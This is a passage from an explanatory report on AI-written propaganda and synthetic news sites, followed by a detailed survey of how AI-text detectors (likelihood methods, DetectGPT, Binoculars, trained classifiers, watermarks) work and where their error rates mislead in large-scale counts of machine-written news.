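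Chatbots handled foreign propaganda well in August, but ChatGPT cited the Beacon in October, probably because there was less competing material about the Beacon's subject. A false story about a war attracts corrections from fact-checkers and large news organisations, and a chatbot that searches for the story will find them. Hardly anyone writes about a House candidate's position on affordability, so 16 flattering articles can make up much of the available material. If this is right, fake local sites are most likely to be cited by chatbots in answers to narrow questions about local politics, which is also where real newspapers have cut back the most.

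Nobody knows how many voters saw such answers. A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question, so one citation of a fake site shows that this can happen, but not how often.

Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, told Huo that the people behind the sites should have disclosed their funding, or at least the link between the sites. She also expects a contest between groups trying to place material in chatbots' answers and AI companies trying to keep it out. Google's better result in October suggests that the companies can succeed at least some of the time.

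### The case that it hardly matters

| Campaign | Where it published | What AI did | Who ran it | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News, 2024–25 | Its own fake outlets, X, TikTok, YouTube | Articles, comments, images, video scripts | Probably a Russian marketing company | 172 followers on X, up to 63,300 views for a video; Category 2 |
| CopyCop, 2025 | More than 300 new sites | Wrote and reworded articles | Dougan, according to Recorded Future | No overall figure |
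| Iranian campaign, 2025–26 | Between about 12 and 20 real outlets, social media | Polished articles, wrote pitches and comments | Possibly a company for hire | Readers not measured; Category 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| US election sites, 2026 | 37 sites | Unclear | Unknown | Readers not measured; ChatGPT cited at least one site |

Sceptics can point out that the only detailed audience figures here are small, and have been from the start. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), its first report of this kind, covered five operations and put none above Category 2. Ben Nimmo, who leads these investigations at OpenAI, argued at the time that generating more content doesn't solve the problem of distributing it (Michigan Public, 2024). CopyCop's growth to hundreds of sites doesn't refute his point, because building sites is the part that has become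 easier.

Operators also have good reasons to exaggerate their impact. In 2024 journalists obtained internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor that ran copies of real European news sites. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, argued in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that the agency had presented Western alarm about its work to its funders as proof of success. If he is right, alarmed news coverage helps such companies win more contracts. OpenAI found similar behaviour in a second operation that it exposed in October 2026. The Russians involved used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and sometimes took credit for events they had not caused.

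The same operation is also the best evidence against the sceptics' view. Its members claimed to have emailed schools in Lima from a fake address, posing as the regional education authority and telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. The news reached Poland, where a far-right member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting a ban on entry for people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI put the operation in Category 5, the first it had rated so highly.

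An average therefore doesn't show the cases that matter most. The yacht story also spread much further than nearly everything else on DCWeekly. An operator who can publish ten thousand articles for very little money may think it worthwhile if just one reaches a parliament, however low the figures are for the rest.

Neither success depended much on AI, which is a problem for this reply. The Lima hoax needed one convincing email. The operators also ran a fake research centre in Latin America, but its unwitting human employees produced much of its published work. OpenAI itself judged that its two October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The cases are good evidence that covert campaigns can occasionally reach politicians, but weak evidence that language models have made this more common.

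Other operations have sought a similar advantage by borrowing reputations, with less success. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community whose index of national sovereignty praises Russia. The institute's website claims UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denies. Most of the posts promoting the institute got few views. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category 3.

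A campaign can also do damage without persuading anybody. Markos Moulitsas, the founder of Daily Kos, said after the Hoskins affair that members of its community already accused each other of being bots because they disagreed, and that the Iranian operation would make this worse. He has no measurements to support this, but a campaign needs very few readers to have this effect, because people who know that some commenters are fake have an easy reason to dismiss real ones.

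The sceptics are probably right about the typical synthetic news site with a political purpose, which almost nobody seems to read. Their case is weaker for planted articles and chatbot answers, because nobody has counted how many people read them.

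## How text detectors work on news, and where they fail

NewsGuard uses Pangram's detector to look for AI content farms, while Jean-Marc Manach doesn't trust detectors. Both positions are reasonable. The best detectors of late 2026 catch about 97 per cent of fully machine-written texts, mostly in English, and almost never flag a human-written one. They do worse in other languages and on text that a person and a model wrote together, which includes much of what synthetic news sites publish.

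Text detectors fall into three families. Likelihood methods measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples. Watermark detectors look for a signal that the model's operator deliberately put in the text.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

A likelihood method runs the text through a language model, called the scoring model, to get the probability of each token given the tokens before it. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) defines a token's "surprisal" as the negative logarithm of this probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal.

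Adding up the logarithms gives the text's log-likelihood. Averaging over the tokens and reversing the logarithm gives its perplexity. For a text of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1:

log-likelihood = ln 0.5 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.1 = −4.61

perplexity = e^(4.61 ÷ 3) = 4.6

A perplexity of 4.6 means that the scoring model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. If the third token had a probability of 0.001 instead, the perplexity would be 21.5. Because language models favour likely tokens, their text tends to have a lower perplexity than human text. The simplest detector therefore flags any text with a perplexity below a cut-off as AI-generated.

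Judging text by how predictable its words are causes errors in both directions. A model's answer to an unusual request contains unusual words, which a detector without access to the request will treat as evidence of a human author. Detectors can also flag predictable human prose as AI-generated. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) describes a test of seven detectors from the early ChatGPT period. They wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers, but almost none by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The essays that all seven flagged had unusually low perplexity, and simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays made the detectors flag more of those too. Detectors could plausibly make the same mistake with routine news reports, which use stock phrases.

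Basani and Chen extract more information from the same probabilities by measuring how surprisal varies within a text. When they compared 200 human essays with 200 by GPT-4 Turbo, the human essays mixed predictable and surprising words more unevenly. Their detector, DivEye, therefore uses nine statistics, including how sharply surprisal changes from one token to the next.

### DetectGPT and its successors

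Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared each text with slightly altered versions of itself. A second model replaces random pairs of words until it has changed about 15 per cent of the text, and repeats this up to 100 times. The scoring model then computes the log-probability of the original and of every altered version:

score = log-probability of the text − mean log-probability of the altered versions

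With made-up numbers and only four alterations, the calculation looks like this:

| | Original | Altered versions | Mean of altered versions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written text | −60 | −66, −64, −67, −63 | −65 | 5 |
| Human-written text | −80 | −79, −83, −81, −77 | −80 | 0 |

A model tends to produce wording that has a higher probability under that model than close alternatives, so nearly any change lowers the probability. People choose their words for other reasons, so a change to human-written text can raise or lower it. DetectGPT also divides the score by the standard deviation of the altered versions and flags the text if the result is above a threshold. The result for the machine-written text here is about 2.7.

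Researchers often report such results as an AUROC, the chance that a random machine-written text gets a more machine-like score than a random human-written one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect detector). On news articles written by GPT-NeoX, an open-weight model, DetectGPT reached 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this kind. But that test used GPT-NeoX both to write the articles and to score them. DetectGPT did worse when Mitchell and colleagues used a different model for scoring.

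Producing and scoring 100 altered versions of every article is slow. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) instead compares each token in the original text with the alternatives at that position, whose probabilities the scoring model has already computed. Suppose the options are "approve" (0.7), "reject" (0.2) and "delay" (0.1). The average log-probability of a token drawn from these is −0.80. "Approve" scores −0.36, above the average, and "delay" scores −2.30, well below it. A text whose tokens are consistently above average is probably machine-written.

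Binoculars, by Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, deals with odd requests by using two closely related models:

score = log-perplexity of the text ÷ log-cross-perplexity

The cross-perplexity measures how surprising the second model's predictions are to the first, given the same text. It estimates how surprising any machine's writing on that subject would be. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The text had a log-perplexity of 2.20, higher than the average for human writing, so a simple cut-off would have classed it as human. But its cross-perplexity was also high. The score, which is the ratio of the two, was 0.73, which implies a cross-perplexity of about 3.0. Scores below 0.901 count as machine-written, so the method classified the text correctly. DetectGPT misclassified the same paragraph.

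The detector Binoculars caught more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's texts in tests on news, stories and student essays, while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000. It had not been trained on ChatGPT's output.

### Training a classifier

A trained classifier takes a text and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which its maker treats as the probability that a machine wrote the text. The classifier is a neural network, usually a language model that engineers have adapted for the purpose. They train it on texts with known authors, adjusting it after each one to make its output more accurate, but they don't specify which features of the text it should use.

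Readers had trusted Grover's propaganda more than propaganda written by people, and its developers used the same model to build one of the first classifiers for AI-written news. It recognised Grover's articles better than classifiers built on other models did, which suggested a weakness, since a classifier can learn the patterns of one model or subject and little else. OpenAI released a detector for GPT-2 in 2019 and put its accuracy at 95 per cent, but later tests found much lower rates, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). When Mitchell and colleagues tested OpenAI's detector on news written by the newer GPT-3, it did better than DetectGPT in English, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.84, but failed altogether in German.

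The choice of training texts therefore matters a great deal. If all the human examples were about local politics and all the machine examples about technology, a classifier could score perfectly by recognising the subject. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes how Pangram avoids this with "mirrors", which are texts that language models write to closely match the content of human ones, so that the main difference is the writing.

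Pangram's developers also found that most examples were very easy, so adding more ordinary ones did little to improve the classifier. They ran an early version over a large pool of human texts and collected the ones it wrongly flagged, which might include an unusually stiff council report. They then added these texts and their mirrors to the training set and trained the classifier again. This method targets false positives and is probably a large part of why Pangram now has so few.

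### Watermarks

A watermark lets a detector identify machine-written text without having to learn how machines write. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens, and divides it again at every position in the text. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely to be chosen. Readers don't notice, because there are usually several good ways to continue a sentence.

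Somebody with the key can recreate the divisions and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person who knows nothing about the key will use green tokens about half the time. For a text with T tokens, G of them green, the test is:

z = (G − T ÷ 2) ÷ √(T ÷ 4)

If 130 of a text's 200 tokens are green, z is 4.2, and only about one human text in 75,000 would have that many by chance. A 20-token text with 13 green tokens has the same share, but its z is only 1.3, and about 13 per cent of human texts of that length would have at least that many. This method is attractive because anybody can estimate its false positive rate in advance, without testing it on human texts.

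However, watermarking works only if the model's operator adds the signal and either shares the key or runs the test for others. OpenAI has not released a watermarking tool, and says it is wary of stigmatising people who rely on AI to write better, such as non-native speakers. Most open-weight models come without a watermark, and whoever runs one controls whether the software adds it. CopyCop, which apparently runs its own copies of Llama, has no reason to watermark its articles. An article without a watermark could therefore come from a person or from any of many models.

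### An Italian content farm, built to be caught

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *AI 'News' Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect*, made their own content-farm model and tested whether readers, likelihood methods and classifiers could detect its output. They started with the first version of Llama, which Meta had trained mostly on English, probably with little Italian outside Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on about 40,000 Italian news articles. They estimate that repeating one such training run and generating the texts would cost about $100.

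Native speakers of Italian judged 400 texts, 100 for each of four models (two sizes of Llama, each with and without the fine-tuning). Humans had written half of each hundred. Participants read the start of an article and then a continuation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a machine had written the continuation. Five people rated each text, and 93 took part in total because different people rated different batches. A text counted as "machine" if its average rating was above 3.

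| Model | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 83.2% | 16.8% |
| Llama 7B, fine-tuned | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Llama 65B | 73.7% | 26.3% |
| Llama 65B, fine-tuned | 64.2% | 35.8% |

DetectGPT was wrong about only 20 per cent of texts when tested against the best model, the fine-tuned Llama 65B. The size of the gap between people and software is uncertain, though. The readers' figure is based on 100 texts, so it has a margin of error of about nine points either way. It also pools the judgments of five people, and one reader alone would probably do worse. DetectGPT had an advantage too, because Puccetti and colleagues set its threshold knowing that exactly half of the texts were machine-written. An investigator looking at a real site doesn't know what share of its texts are machine-written.

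Fine-tuning made the articles harder for people to spot but slightly easier for DetectGPT to detect. Without fine-tuning, Llama sometimes switched to English in the middle of an Italian article, and readers could tell immediately that the article was machine-generated. The likelihood methods missed these switches, probably because a model trained mostly on English assigns high probability to English words.

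### Why the better detectors were still impractical

DetectGPT needed the probabilities from the very model that had written the articles, and a content farm isn't going to hand those over. Puccetti and colleagues looked for a way round this by fine-tuning three newer models on Italian news and having each one score the others' articles. The AUROCs were:

| Scoring model | Articles by Llama 2 13B | Articles by Llama 2 7B | Articles by Mistral 7B |
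|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.94 |

DetectGPT worked well when the scoring model and the writing model were the same. Otherwise it did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. An investigator wouldn't need all of the farm's training articles, since DetectGPT still scored between 0.80 and 0.86 using a copy of the model fine-tuned on 3 per cent of them. But the investigator would have to know which model the farm had started from, and there are now a great many. Averaging the scores from all three models helped only a little.

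Training a classifier requires many of the farm's articles, but not access to its model. The classifiers in this study were right 84 to 92 per cent of the time after training on 8,000 texts, and 81 to 86 per cent after 4,000. With 2,000, most of them were close to guessing. Half of the training texts were machine-written, so the best results required 4,000 articles from the farm. Prototype.Press, at 53 articles a day, would have taken 75 days to publish that many, while the French site that was copying 6,000 articles a day would have taken less than a day. Someone must also establish, without the classifier's help, that a machine wrote those articles before they can be used for training.

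Puccetti and colleagues concluded that there was no practical way to detect AI-generated news sites. That was a fair conclusion about the methods they tried, but they did not try a commercial detector already trained on many models' output.

### General-purpose detectors in 2026

General-purpose detectors have since become much better. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested Pangram and two research classifiers on 36,427 texts from 24 public collections, including news, essays, fiction and peer reviews. They also tested ten language models with no special training in detection. Each model was given one text and asked to judge who came up with its ideas and who wrote its prose.

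| Detector | Type | Human-written English texts flagged | Fully machine-written texts caught | Human ideas in machine prose caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | Commercial classifier | 0 of 9,687 | 96.7% | Not scored |
| ProseLens | Research classifier | 0.03% | 93.9% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Language model | 0.01% | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Language model | 0.10% | 98.6% | 82.4% |
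| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Language model | 2.15% | 93.4% | 62.5% |

This is a recent change. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about the prose only 55 per cent of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94 per cent of the time. Asking a model can also be cheaper: Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 texts at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram.

Pangram may still flag some human writing, despite its score of zero. If a detector makes no mistakes in n texts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which here is about one in 3,000. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the earlier release Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a period when machine-written pages should have been very rare. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts, but a sample that small can't rule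 out an error rate of 1.5 per cent.

The evidence on current news is weaker. Desai and colleagues also used 1,000 news articles published after the release of all the models in that test. Nobody knew for certain whether a person or AI had written each article, so the team treated Pangram's labels as correct. The language models' labels matched Pangram's on 93 to 98 per cent of the articles, and the models flagged as AI-written between 0.5 and 5 per cent of those Pangram had labelled human. Some of these disagreements may be Pangram's mistakes, but the comparison can't show how many. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram Labs.

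A language model can also give reasons for its verdict, which a classifier usually can't. Those reasons are useful leads, but they may not be what decided the verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a human must have written a text because a date in it came before the spread of language models. In texts with human ideas but machine prose, it was right only 35 per cent of the time when it used this argument, compared with 80 per cent in general. Yet when the researchers changed every year in 190 texts to 2026, at most four of its verdicts changed, no more than when they asked again without changing the years.

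### Short texts

A single token is very weak evidence, so a detector needs to combine hundreds of them to become reliable. If machine-written tokens scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than human ones on average, and tokens were independent, the AUROC would be about 0.70 for a text of 25 tokens, 0.86 for 100 and 0.98 for 400. Real tokens depend on their neighbours, so the gain from length is smaller, but Hans and colleagues found that detection did improve as they gave Binoculars more of each document.

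A full news article is usually long enough for a text detector to judge, but a headline, a photo caption or a two-sentence breaking story is not. Better software can't add evidence that the text doesn't contain.

### New models and other languages

Geng and Poibeau's *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites a test in which Binoculars reached an AUROC of at least 0.88 on text by several models but only 0.55 on text by Claude, barely better than guessing. Ibrahim and Zaki found a similar drop on comments by GLM-5.2. Binoculars relies on two models from 2023, and newer models may write text that those two predict less well.

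A trained classifier may miss articles from a new model until its makers update it with samples from that model. The strong detectors of 2026 seem to cope reasonably well in the meantime. On 200 stories too new to have been in their training data, their accuracy was at most 3.4 per cent lower than on older fiction. Deliberate attempts to evade detection can lower any of these figures.

Some researchers think that progress in language models will eventually make detection impossible. There is a mathematical argument for this, which Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues published in 2023. Let D be the distance between the texts that people write and the texts that a model writes, from 0 if the two are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. Then for any detector:

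AUROC ≤ ½ + D − D² ÷ 2

If D is 0.2, no detector can do better than 0.68. The formula is correct, but it doesn't imply that D is shrinking. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that the largest models of 2023 were still easy to detect, and so are models three years later. A model can become much more capable without writing more like a person. D also tends to be larger for longer texts, because small differences add up.

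A more immediate problem is that detectors miss many machine-written texts in languages other than English. In one collection of such texts, Pangram 4 caught only 70.8 per cent and an open detector caught 36.3 per cent. Both figures are averages, and Pangram may do better in French than in a language with less training material. Still, a miss rate of about three in ten gives some support to Manach's decision to rely on other signs. Desai and colleagues left non-English texts out of their false positive rates because they suspected that software had translated some of the supposedly human ones.

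Detectors' old bias against non-native writers of English seems to have shrunk a great deal. Desai and colleagues' collection includes 657 essays by people learning English. If those essays were among the 9,687 trusted human texts, as they appear to have been, Pangram flagged none of them.

### Edited and mixed text

All these error rates rest on the assumption that each text has one author. When a reporter writes a story and a chatbot corrects the grammar, it isn't obvious whether a detector should label it human or machine-written. Desai and colleagues counted any text that had passed through a model as machine-written, even in a set where the lightest edits had changed a median of 2 per cent of the words. They did not score Pangram on these texts because it applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing.

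*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) suggests the threshold can be quite low in practice. In the study, a model lightly edited human-written abstracts of research papers. Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80 per cent of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 per cent. Neither flagged the original 2013 to 2015 abstracts. The detectors were evidently picking up the model's edits, but a person who had done all the research and most of the writing would have received the same flag as someone who had done neither.

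AI editing leaves weaker and less regular traces than AI writing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found no stable pattern in broad measures of style, but some words were far more common in AI-edited text than in human text. "Notably" was 27 times as common, and "consequently" about 21 times.

Some detectors have a third label, "mixed", but it is much less reliable than the others. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" verdicts were also counted, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when both "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts were counted.

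*MixDetect* (2026) tries to measure how much a model changed a text instead of just labelling it. It estimates how much the model changed each word, then multiplies the share of the text that was edited by how heavy the editing was. Light changes to 40 per cent of an article and heavy changes to 10 per cent can give the same score, but the word-by-word estimates could show an editor which sentences to ask the reporter about.

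Mixed text matters more for news than for most kinds of writing because synthetic news sites often reword real reports, producing articles with human ideas in machine prose. The best language models caught a little over 80 per cent of texts of this type, and ProseLens caught fewer than half. Detection rates for complete rewrites are probably higher, since the category also includes very light edits.

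In harder cases, a detector correctly flags the use of AI, but the editor still doesn't know what to do. The columns by "Ervin Hoskins" may have started as human drafts that ChatGPT polished, and a detector might well have flagged them. It might just as easily have flagged a column by a real professor in Tehran who had used ChatGPT to improve her English.

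## What detectors can and cannot do across millions of articles

Researchers who run a detector on a million articles can't follow up each flag by phoning the reporter, as an editor with one suspicious article can, so they have to rely on the detector's error rates. How far they can trust its flags also depends on the base rate, which is the share of the articles that are AI-generated.

Suppose that a detector has a true positive rate of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and that somebody runs it on 100,000 articles:

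| Machine-written articles | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (5%) | 4,750 | 950 | 5,700 | 83% |
| 500 (0.5%) | 475 | 995 | 1,470 | 32% |

The detector is equally good in both rows, but in the second more than two thirds of the flags are wrong.

The best detectors of late 2026 could largely avoid this problem. Desai and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. At that rate, the second row would have only about ten wrong flags, and precision would be 98 per cent. But they measured it on texts they had good reason to believe were human, and a detector may do worse on whatever texts a researcher collects.

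In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, researchers set Open Pangram, a free model from the company behind Pangram, to a cut-off at which it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human texts in a test collection. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web, and it flagged 4.5 per cent of English pages and 28.5 per cent of pages that combined English with another language. With a false positive rate of 4.5 per cent, the precision in the two rows above would fall to 53 and 10 per cent.

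### Correcting the total

Researchers can still estimate how many articles are machine-written, even if they can't trust the individual flags. The flagged share combines correct and wrong flags:

flagged share = true positive rate × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction that produced the range for South Korean election comments:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

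In the second row, the detector flags 1.47 per cent of articles, and (1.47 − 1) ÷ (95 − 1) gives the correct share of machine-written articles, 0.5 per cent. The correction doesn't show which of the 1,470 flagged articles are machine-written. When such articles are rare, a small error in the assumed false positive rate can also change the estimate a lot. Researchers who assumed a rate of 1.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent would get 0.3 per cent, and those who assumed 1.5 per cent would get a negative number.

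*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), provides the data needed for this correction but does not apply it. The researchers ran Open Pangram on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web, taken between January 2021 and July 2026. The detector flagged 10 per cent of the pages in the last snapshot. For .com pages, the flagged share rose from 1.09 per cent in early 2021 to 9.35 per cent in early 2026.

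The 2021 figure can serve as the false positive rate if nearly all of those flags were wrong. Pew Research Center thinks they probably were. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* offers independent support, because in one of its samples the commercial detector Pangram 4 cleared all 1,593 of the old pages that Open Pangram had flagged. The calculation also assumes that the false positive rate was the same in 2026, although the web had changed and some people may have begun writing more like chatbots.

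The true positive rate is harder to pin down, because nobody knows for certain which web pages are machine-written:

| Assumed true positive rate | Estimated share of .com pages in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8.8% |
| 72% | 11.6% |
| 50% | 16.9% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, because Open Pangram caught about 72 per cent of fully machine-written English texts in collections its makers had not used for training, though with a different cut-off from Pew's. Sampling error matters less, shifting the flagged share by only about 0.3 percentage points either way.

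The correction is useless for government sites because so few pages were flagged. Pew's .gov figures of 0.41 per cent in early 2021 and 0.76 per cent in early 2026 represent about two and five flagged pages, respectively.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* puts the share of .com pages with machine-written or machine-edited text at 29.5 per cent in August 2026. Pew's figures would match that result only if Open Pangram had caught just 29 per cent or so of such pages. Two careful teams thus got very different answers from the same detector and the same web archive. This study covered a slightly later date than Pew's, included other languages and left out pages with under 500 characters of main text. It also used a different cut-off, which seems to have flagged more pages. It is unclear how much of the gap each difference explains.

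A high rate of agreement between detectors can also be misleading. Pew reports that Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 3.3 agreed on 96 per cent of pages. However, two detectors that each flagged a random 5 per cent of pages would agree about 90 per cent of the time, because both would leave most pages unflagged. Pew's statistic that adjusts for chance agreement implies that each detector flagged only about 63 per cent of the pages the other flagged, assuming both flagged equal numbers.

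### Early counts of machine-written news

*Machine-Made Media* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023), the first large count of news articles, ran into the same difficulty. The study trained its own classifier and ran it on 15.46 million articles from 3,074 news sites. Between January 2022 and May 2023, the share of articles it flagged as machine-generated rose from 0.88 to 1.39 per cent on mainstream sites, and from 0.39 to 2.22 per cent on sites that other researchers had classed as unreliable.

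The researchers chose a cut-off that wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of human-written articles from 2015. Correcting for that false positive rate gives negative shares of AI-generated articles for both groups of sites in January 2022, which is impossible. The rate on these sites must have been lower than in the test, but it isn't clear by how much.

The increase is easier to interpret, because a constant false positive rate cancels out. The classifier detected about 64 per cent of articles that ChatGPT had rewritten from human originals. If it did equally well on real sites, the rise of 1.83 percentage points on unreliable sites would correspond to a true rise of about 2.9 points. Hanley and Durumeric describe the rise as 474 per cent, but that figure is relative to a starting level that may have been mostly false positives.

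Older automated systems probably produced some of the articles flagged early on, and Hanley and Durumeric count such articles as synthetic. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, the classifier flagged 42.5 per cent of articles on opensecrets.org, which tracks money in American politics. Some outlets had already used templates for financial news for years. A count like this can therefore mix articles written by language models with articles produced by the kind of software behind the early pink slime sites.

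*Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) guarded better against false positives. It examined more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024 and counted an article as machine-written only if at least two of three detectors flagged it. On about 17,000 *Washington Post* articles from 2012 to 2017, the detectors had false positive rates of 0.04, 0.12 and 2.97 per cent. Any pair must include at least one of the two detectors with the lower rates, so the combined rate on those articles was at most the sum of those two rates, 0.16 per cent.

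Ansari and colleagues found that the flagged share of opinion pieces rose about tenfold in local papers after ChatGPT's release and nearly ninefold in college papers. The increases are much more believable than their exact sizes, because the starting numbers were small. For example, if the detectors had flagged three of the 2,475 local opinion pieces from 2020 to 2022 and 16 of the 1,352 from the next two years, the share would have risen roughly tenfold, but one more early flag would reduce that to about sevenfold. The researchers also noticed that some flagged items from radio and broadcast outlets were weather forecasts or subscription adverts that appeared to come from templates.

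### American newspapers in 2025

By the summer of 2025, machine-written news was common enough that a good detector's false positives hardly affected the total. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers had published online that summer. The team included three researchers from the study of expert readers and staff of Pangram Labs. Pangram labelled 9.1 per cent of the articles as at least partly machine-written, and a little over half of those as fully machine-written.

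To check for false positives, the team looked at 5,029 opinion pieces published in three national newspapers before December 2022. Pangram had flagged 5 of them, or about 0.1 per cent. If it wrongly flagged articles in the main collection at the same rate, about 170 of its roughly 17,000 flags there would be wrong. The real number may be higher, because national opinion pieces are a poor guide to how Pangram handles local weather and sports reports, but it would have to be much higher to change the overall finding.

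The overall share of articles flagged as AI is also more reliable than the label on any one article. On a test set of 1,000 articles, GPTZero matched 98.4 per cent of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78.4 per cent of its "AI" labels. If that pattern held for the whole collection, GPTZero would flag about 8.6 per cent of articles, almost the same share as Pangram, but many of them would be different articles.

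AI use varied widely by circulation, owner and subject. Pangram flagged 1.7 per cent of articles in papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent in smaller ones. The share was over 15 per cent at two newspaper owners, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but under 1 per cent at Hearst. AI use was most common in weather articles. Pangram flagged 81 per cent of those at Advance Publications, which disclosed its use of AI for them.

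Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI. Two of the newspapers publicly banned AI use. Pangram may have been wrong about those two articles, or the editors may not have known that their writers were using AI.

The team also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found that 41 of the articles labelled machine-written contained at least one fabricated or incorrect claim of the kind that language models produce, compared with 5 of those labelled human-written. A machine-written label is therefore some evidence that an article needs checking. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the two groups may also have differed in subject and in how carefully their newspapers edited them.

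The share has probably grown since. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 news articles published after the release of the latest models, and Pangram did not label 188 of them human. But they collected the articles to test detectors, so the set may not represent American news.

Researchers know less about other countries. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) says that nobody had previously measured how much Turkish news was machine-written. In a survey it cites, a quarter of journalists used AI for social media content and writing news.

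### Real newspapers among the flags

When NewsGuard began its search in 2023, a site full of machine-written articles was very likely to be a content farm. An investigator who assumed today that a flagged article came from a content farm would wrongly accuse many real newspapers.

In the American newspaper study, at least 200 newspapers had published a flagged article. Russell and colleagues identified one paper, *Argonaut*, as entirely AI-generated, with invented reporters. If *Argonaut* was the only fake outlet in the collection, treating every paper with a flagged article as fake would have a precision of at most 0.5 per cent, even if Pangram was right about every article. The team may have missed other fakes, but it would have to have missed a great many for this to be a sensible test.

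All the *Argonaut* articles the team mentions were machine-written, compared with about one in eleven articles across the collection. Measuring the share of machine-written articles on each site requires a sample of that site's articles.

### Fifty articles from one site

Suppose that an investigator draws 50 articles at random from each site, runs the detector from the first example on them, and flags the site if the detector flags at least 25. If the detector's errors are independent, the results are:

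| Outlet | Machine-written share | Expected flags out of 50 | Chance of flagging the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper that does not use AI | 0% | 0.5 | Practically zero |
| Newspaper with the average share in 2025 | 9% | 4.7 | Practically zero |
| Newspaper that uses AI for half its articles | 50% | 24 | 44% |
| Synthetic news site | 100% | 47.5 | Practically certain |

The number of suspicious articles required to flag a site matters a great deal. If one were enough, an investigator who checked 50 articles per site with a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written articles would wrongly flag about 40 per cent of the newspapers that never used AI.

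The same sample gives a rough estimate of how much of a site is machine-written. If the detector flags 10 of the 50 articles, the corrected share is about 20 per cent, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a site that occasionally uses AI from one that is entirely machine-written, but not to rank newspapers by how much they use it.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) tested pooling page scores on more than 11,000 sites of known origin. The human-written sites came from a 2014 web archive. To create the machine-written ones, the researchers kept the layout of real sites and had language models write the main text. They ran the detector Binoculars on each page, and a simple classifier judged each site from the spread of its scores. With one page per site, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.70 per cent of human-written sites and missed 15.2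 per cent of machine-written ones. With 15 pages, these rates fell to 0.12 and 1.5 per cent.

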